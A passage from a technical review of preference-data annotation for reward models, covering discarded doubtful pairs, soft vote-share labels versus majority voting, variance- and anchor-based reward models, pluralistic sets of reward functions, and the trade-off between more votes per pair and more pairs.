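*Multimodal RewardBench 2* relies more on discarding pairs. For its three generation tasks, nine models first judged every pair twice, and only pairs on which fewer than 90% of the verdicts matched went to human annotators. Three annotators then rated each answer on separate criteria, such as faithfulness to the prompt, before giving an overall preference. Hu and colleagues removed pairs with widely spread ratings, tied majorities or an average rating near the middle of the scale. They kept 3,000 of about 5,900 pairs.

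They report over 90% agreement among experts on the final pairs, but the filter guarantees much of that agreement. The discarded half also doesn't show how common doubtful pairs are in general, because the models had already removed the easy pairs. For reasoning questions, Hu and colleagues again used known answers and had people verify the reasoning.

### Written guidelines for each pair

Instructions for a whole dataset can't cover every pair. In text-only work on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had a language model write notes for each pair before anyone labelled it. The notes give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for choosing between these two answers. For the most trusted part of the data, people checked and edited the notes as well as the labels.

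The notes on objectivity and controversy help annotators separate undecidable pairs from contested ones. If the preference is objective, the annotator should look for the missing fact. The protocol requires annotators to check facts with a search engine and to test code by running it. They may consult language models but must make the final judgement themselves. If the preference is subjective, a search will not settle it, so the guideline has to state which qualities count.

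Liu and colleagues report that the annotation protocol helped in their ablations. Their reward models, trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, led the open models on seven text benchmarks, but some of that lead must come from the size of the training set, which has 26 million pairs. For images, a search could identify a landmark or a type of aircraft, but probably not the name on a blurred sign. *Omni-Reward* (2025) applies a related idea to multimodal data by judging answers against written criteria.

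### Will the data drift towards short answers?

Reference answers exist mainly for questions with short, checkable answers. If developers rely on them, the preference data may contain many sums and multiple-choice questions but few descriptions. Existing datasets already lean this way. About 75% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench come from questions or tasks with known answers, as do about 77% of the samples in MMPR.

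One option is to write longer references. Yu and colleagues paired each of 360 open-ended instructions in a benchmark with a thorough description of the image, and report that automatic verdicts using these descriptions agreed with people 96% of the time. By contrast, in the RLHF-V study, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect invented content on another benchmark because its reference texts left out too much. Both results come from evaluating models that answer questions, so they don't show how well such references would work for labelling training pairs.

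Another reply is that long answers can be checked claim by claim without a reference. This has better support, because the RLAIF-V training data included long descriptions and the resulting models hallucinated less in them. But the method skips opinions and anything else that isn't a factual claim. Even if the data covers long answers, the reward model may therefore learn about accuracy but little about whether a description is clear or useful.

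### What happens to hard images?

Discarding pairs that annotators can't judge leaves the reward model untrained on images such as blurred photographs. Users will still upload them, and a scalar reward model always returns a score. It is also common to discard other doubtful pairs. For example, *RubricRM* (2026), a reward model for generated images, removes ties and pairs with two bad answers from its test data.

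Removing pairs that nobody can settle loses little, because their labels would only have been guesses. The objection is stronger for pairs that an expert could have settled, because removing them leaves a gap in the data that better labels would fill.

Developers could also collect labels on a sharp photograph and then blur it for training. This is risky if the blur hides the evidence, because the chosen answer then states something that the model can't see. Random cropping, a standard way to vary training images, can similarly cut out objects that the text mentions. When Yu and colleagues used it in the RLHF-V study, the share of answers with invented or wrong content rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, although object errors fell from 21.9% to 18.5%. Neither change is conclusive, because the test had only 146 items. Accuracy on a much larger set of visual questions fell from 80.0% to 77.1%.

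A safer approach is to change the answers along with the image. If the sign is unreadable, the chosen answer can say so and the rejected one can name a street. Annotators can settle that pair easily. Multimodal RewardBench tests judges on 508 similar pairs, with questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor. The chosen answer is "unclear", and the rejected answer makes an unsupported guess. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose "unclear" 94.5% of the time and GPT-4o 74.8%, but an 11-billion-parameter Llama model only 20.9%. Preferences about answer length may explain part of this spread, as they seem to for scalar models. Even so, some judges do not learn to reward an admission of uncertainty without help.

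None of these studies trained a vision-language reward model with and without such pairs, so their benefit on blurred or specialist images is still a prediction. The filtered benchmarks don't test this prediction either. Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3% accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* was measured on pairs that people could judge with confidence, and it could be much lower on the kind of pair Hu and colleagues discarded.

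## Contested pairs: keeping the split vote in training

More information does not settle a contested pair, because the annotators already have the facts. Suppose three of five annotators prefer the short answer about the man repairing a bicycle and two prefer the long one. Developers who collect several votes usually record only the majority's choice, but they could keep the 3–2 split and train on it.

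### The argument against majority voting

The argument has four steps:

1. Some disagreement comes from differences in what people value, not from mistakes.
2. A majority vote turns a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote into the same label.
3. The Bradley-Terry loss receives only the label, so at the same margin it pushes equally hard on both pairs.
4. The reward model therefore becomes equally confident about both, and an answering model trained on its scores neglects the minority.

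Xu and colleagues support the first step with figures from *Diverging Preferences*, which attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two text datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to pure annotation error. The rest may include undecidable pairs, so the figures don't show that three quarters were contested.

The second and third steps follow from how the labels and the loss work. The fourth is too strong, because a reward model also learns from similar pairs. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the short answer wins a majority in 68% of five-person panels. The other panels favor the long answer, and their labels limit the margin. The best margin is therefore 0.77, instead of the 0.41 that matches the real split.

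| Annotators per majority vote | Margin if 60% prefer A | Margin if 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| 15 | 1.31 | 10.30 |

Using one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair thus preserves the split across many pairs, while majority voting exaggerates the preference more as the panel grows. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.77 multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 2,100, compared with the factor of 58 calculated earlier for a margin of 0.41.

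In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observed that text-only reward models trained on majority labels had larger margins than those trained on vote shares.

### Vote shares as training targets

A soft label replaces the fixed winner with the vote share. Write v for the share of annotators who chose A, and m for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The loss is

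L_soft = −v log σ(m) − (1 − v) log σ(−m)

This is the averaged Bradley-Terry loss from earlier with v in place of p, so it is again lowest at margins of 0.41 and 2.20 for vote shares of 0.6 and 0.9. If the margin on the 60% pair reaches 2.20, the soft label reduces it with a strength of 0.3, while a majority label would still increase it with a strength of 0.1.

Developers can do this with existing software by including five copies of the pair, three labelled for A and two for B. The average loss is the same as for one copy with v = 0.6.

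With only three annotators, though, the vote share can take just four values, and neither 0.41 nor 2.20 is available as a target.

| Votes for A | Target margin | Frequency if 60% prefer A | Frequency if 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | No finite value | 21.6% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 43.2% | 24.3% |
| 1 of 3 | −0.69 | 28.8% | 2.7% |
| 0 of 3 | No finite value | 6.4% | 0.1% |

When 60% of people prefer A, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a majority of them will choose B 35% of the time. The share of the three who choose A has a standard error of 0.28. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 24 annotators.

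When only a few annotators label each pair, the share who prefer one response is a rough estimate for that pair, but such shares can still be used to train a model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that having few annotators adds the same constant to every candidate model's expected squared error, so it doesn't change which model is best. The constant is the average of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n is the number of annotators per pair.

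The results for soft labels are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on two text datasets with several votes per pair. They tested the models' accuracy on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 8,000 pairs | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| MultiPref, 8,000 pairs | Vote share | 71.7% | 59.3% |
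| HelpSteer3, 20,000 pairs | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3, 20,000 pairs | Vote share | 79.4% | 60.9% |

Soft labels should improve a reward model's predicted probabilities more than its accuracy, since a 60% vote share and a majority label favour the same answer. They did so on PPE-P, where the mean squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.295 to 0.236 for the MultiPref model and from 0.285 to 0.267 for the HelpSteer3 model. On RewardBench, however, the MultiPref model had a lower error with majority labels (0.194 against 0.209).

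Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models in reinforcement learning and scored the resulting answers with a stronger reward model. Answers soon got worse when the majority-label model was used for training, but Fang and colleagues report no such decline with the soft-label model. This agrees with the arithmetic on exaggerated margins, though it is one experiment, and the model trained to produce the answers had one billion parameters.

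### A mean and a variance for each answer

Soft labels still record disagreement only as a smaller margin, so an evenly contested pair looks the same as an exact tie. Fang and colleagues therefore give each answer two numbers, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. They assume that the value of an answer follows a normal distribution with these parameters, so the probability that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

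where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the role of σ.

Preference pairs alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations. For example, a 60% share requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.25, which could come from means 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or means 1 apart with a combined spread of 4. More generally, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor leaves all predicted shares unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean.

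Anchors fix the scale. An anchor is a quality threshold, and its label records whether an answer's value exceeds it. An answer exceeds threshold τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). One anchor isn't enough, because stretching all rewards around τ changes neither the share of answers that pass nor the share that win. Two anchors τ₁ < τ₂ give two equations for the two unknowns. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding normal quantiles Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

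s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and two answers each pass the upper threshold half the time, so both have a mean of 1. If the first passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the second 98%, their standard deviations are about 2 and 1. The first answer is more divisive, though both are equally good on average.

The model has a shared language-model backbone with one linear head for the mean and another for the variance. Training minimizes the soft-label loss, with Φ in place of σ, plus a weighted loss for placing each answer below, between or above the anchors. Existing datasets rarely have anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues made them from the scores of either the Skywork reward model or two DeepSeek-V4 judges.

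| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, no variance | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

These accuracies are on RewardBench, where adding a variance without anchors made little difference, while adding anchors raised accuracy with every source of labels. In a test with a smaller model, half the anchor data was enough to beat nearly all the baselines. The gain from anchors was less consistent on PPE-P, where the soft-label model trained on MultiPref (59.3%) beat the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors (58.2%).

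It isn't clear that the anchors help by identifying the variance. Stretching or shifting all rewards together does not change the order of the answers, so accuracy shouldn't depend on fixing the scale. The anchors also add another AI model's quality scores to training, which the baselines did not have. A soft-label model trained with the same scores would be a fairer comparison. The estimated variance also may not match the spread of human opinion, because the AI scores help to determine it.

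### A probability for each quality level

A normal distribution has one peak, so it represents an answer that half of people love and half dislike as mediocre with a wide spread. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* can represent both peaks. It asks a language model to rate one answer from 1 to 9, takes the probabilities of the nine digits as the next token, and rescales them to sum to one. Write p_A(i) for the probability that answer A gets rating i. Then

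P(A preferred to B) = Σ_i p_A(i) Σ_{j<i} p_B(j)

This adds up the probabilities of every combination in which A has the higher rating. If A is equally likely to be rated 2 or 8 and B is certain to be rated 5, each answer wins half the time. If both are certain to be rated 5, neither wins. Unlike soft labels, the rating distributions distinguish an even split from a tie.

But the pairs don't show which answer is divisive. Giving A the certain 5 and B the split rating would predict the same votes. The good, normal and bad quality labels described earlier help here, much as anchors do.

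Training used about 130,000 text pairs, each labelled with a single winner rather than a vote share. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on the benchmarks tested. Adding quality labels barely changed the average over four benchmarks (73.9% against 74.2%), but it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy in predicting an answer's quality level from 10.6% to 5.2%. These results are good for rating answers, but they don't show whether the predicted distributions match human disagreement.

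The paper's distinction between error and disagreement also leaves out contested pairs. The paper counts a pair as an annotation error and drops it if the chosen answer has a lower quality label than the rejected one, which affected fewer than 0.1% of samples. Disagreement means that annotators accept the same winner but rate the gap differently, for example when one labels the answers good and normal and another labels them good and bad. Two people who choose opposite winners for good reasons do not fit this definition, and one of their labels would probably count as an error.

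### Several reward functions that vote

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward with a small set of reward functions r₁, …, r_k, whose weights α₁, …, α_k sum to one. Each function votes for the answer it scores higher. The predicted vote share for A is the total weight of the functions that favour A:

v̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[ r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B) ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between v̂ and the true share p is at most ε. (Here ε is a tolerance, not a flip rate.) For the bicycle pair, functions with a total weight of 0.6 should favour the short answer. The same weights must also fit every other pair.

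They prove that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough. Random sampling shows why. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would bring it down to 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt with all the true shares known, so in practice they build the set step by step:

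1. Train a first reward model on the vote shares.
2. Calculate the difference between each observed share and the share that the current set predicts.
3. Train another reward model to fit these differences and add it to the set.
4. Readjust all the weights and repeat from step 2.

The method needs no information about who cast each vote. Halpern and colleagues tested it on four text datasets, using sets of up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B.

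| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from model scores | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

Two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest possible error of a single reward function that always sides with the majority. Gains tapered off at around six models.

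A single reward function is easy to beat in this test because it can only predict a share of 0 or 1. On a pair that splits annotators 60/40, its squared error is at least 0.16. Two exactly opposed functions with equal weights would predict an even split on every pair, for an error of 0.01 on this one. Across a dataset, always predicting an even split beats the best single function whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The improvements on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are therefore more informative. The main comparison also leaves out a single model with soft labels, which can predict a share of 0.6.

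### Nineteen annotators per image pair

All three designs were tested on text. For generated images, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a related reward model built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. It scores how well an image fits a text prompt and how good it looks. Between 9 and 19 people compared each newly annotated pair, after passing a test by judging at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly. Average agreement was 76.5%, up from 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset.

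The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image's reward, then averages σ(r₁ − r₂) over the two normal distributions to get the probability that the first image is preferred. Ma and colleagues compared this uncertainty-aware loss with the ordinary one.

| Test set | Ordinary loss | Uncertainty-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
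| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |

Accuracy rose on every test set, but by only 0.1 to 2.2 points, with one result for each loss.

HPSv3's loss takes one winner per pair rather than a vote share. Ma and colleagues used the many votes on newly annotated pairs mainly to remove disagreement, keeping a pair only when confidence in its label was at least 0.95. One pair with eight of nine votes on one side had a confidence of 0.98, so the threshold permits some dissent but excludes evenly split pairs. The other training pairs came from existing datasets and from users' own choices on Midjourney, an image generator, and probably left some uncertainty for the new loss to handle.

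### More votes or more pairs?

Five votes on one pair cost about as much as one vote on each of five pairs. Xu and colleagues accept that preserving disagreement costs more but argue that it is worth it. For training a reward model, however, spending the money on new pairs is often better.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two accurate descriptions, and can afford B votes in total. The true share varies from pair to pair with variance V, and Q is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs. With n votes per pair, the variance of the estimated average share is

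(nV + Q) / B

which is lowest at n = 1. If the average share is 0.6 and V = 0.04, then Q = 0.20. One vote per pair gives a variance of 0.24/B, and five give 0.40/B, so the second plan needs about 1.7 times as many votes for the same precision. The learning guarantee of Halpern and colleagues points the same way. Their bound tightens as the number of pairs grows, and extra votes per pair reduce only the constant error that all models share.

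Repeated votes still have some uses. If a large model memorises its labels, a 3–2 vote limits the margin to 0.41, while a single label sets no limit. Repeated votes are also the only way to tell whether a particular pair is contested, which matters most in a test set. None of the main experiments above compares the two ways of spending a fixed budget.

Keeping existing votes takes almost no extra work. Multimodal RewardBench and MER 2026 both collected three votes per pair and used them to choose a label or discard the pair. Xu and colleagues ask developers to release each annotator's votes, as HelpSteer2's developers did after first publishing only average scores.

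### Other reasons for a 60% vote

A vote share of 0.6 has several possible causes. On a contested pair, 60% of people may prefer the short answer. On an undecidable pair, 20% of annotators may know the right answer while the rest guess, which also gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. On a pair with a clear winner, 40% of annotators may have overlooked an invented object. The soft-label loss sets the same margin of 0.41 in every case, but only the first split reflects a preference worth preserving. In the last case, the loss trains the reward model to treat the invented object as a minor fault.

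Xu and colleagues reply that treating all disagreement as error is also a mistake, but they acknowledge that it is still difficult to reliably tell genuine disagreement from error. The objection probably matters more for images than for text, since written critiques in *Align Anything* raised agreement mainly on image questions.

Predicting a variance does not solve this, because the spread could come from annotators' ignorance or from their different tastes. Developers can reduce the problem by first checking the facts, either against a reference answer or claim by claim, and then collecting preference votes only on what remains. If annotators split over two accurate descriptions of the bicycle repair, they are then much more likely to be disagreeing about length or detail.

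### One score for the answering model

Best-of-N sampling has to pick one answer, so a soft label of 0.6 for the short answer doesn't help the 40% who prefer the long one. In reinforcement learning, a single score can preserve the split if β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is large enough. At β = 1, a score margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the short answer by 1.5. If the starting model gave both answers equal probability, the trained model would choose the short one 60% of the time and the long one 40%. If developers use a smaller β to get higher rewards, it would choose the short answer more than 60% of the time.

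Fang and colleagues combine the mean and variance into one score, r + Φ⁻¹(q)s, where a low q penalises uncertain answers. At q = 0.1, this is r − 1.28s. The two answers from the anchor example, both with a mean of 1, would score −1.56 and −0.28, so the less divisive one ranks higher. In best-of-N sampling, lower values of q led to better answers according to the stronger reward model. That result supports caution about unreliable scores, but it doesn't show that minorities are better served. The rule can penalise an answer because some people like it far more than others do.

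Developers can train a separate answering model for each reward function in a set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, choosing the model that fits a user's stated preference, or picking a model at random according to the reward functions' weights. A user who wants brief descriptions could then get them whatever the majority prefers. Training and storing a model for each function multiplies the compute and storage needed. Their experiments measured calibration and the variety of rankings but did not test whether users were more satisfied.

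Matching the votes on pairs also does not guarantee a fair choice among three or more answers. Suppose half of all users rank a short description first, a medium one second and a long one last, and the other half do the reverse. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks the medium description first. Now suppose half rank them medium, short, long, and the other half long, short, medium. Every pair still splits evenly, but half the users now rank the medium description first. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise votes cannot distinguish such cases, and suggest asking annotators to rank several answers or pick the best of a larger set.
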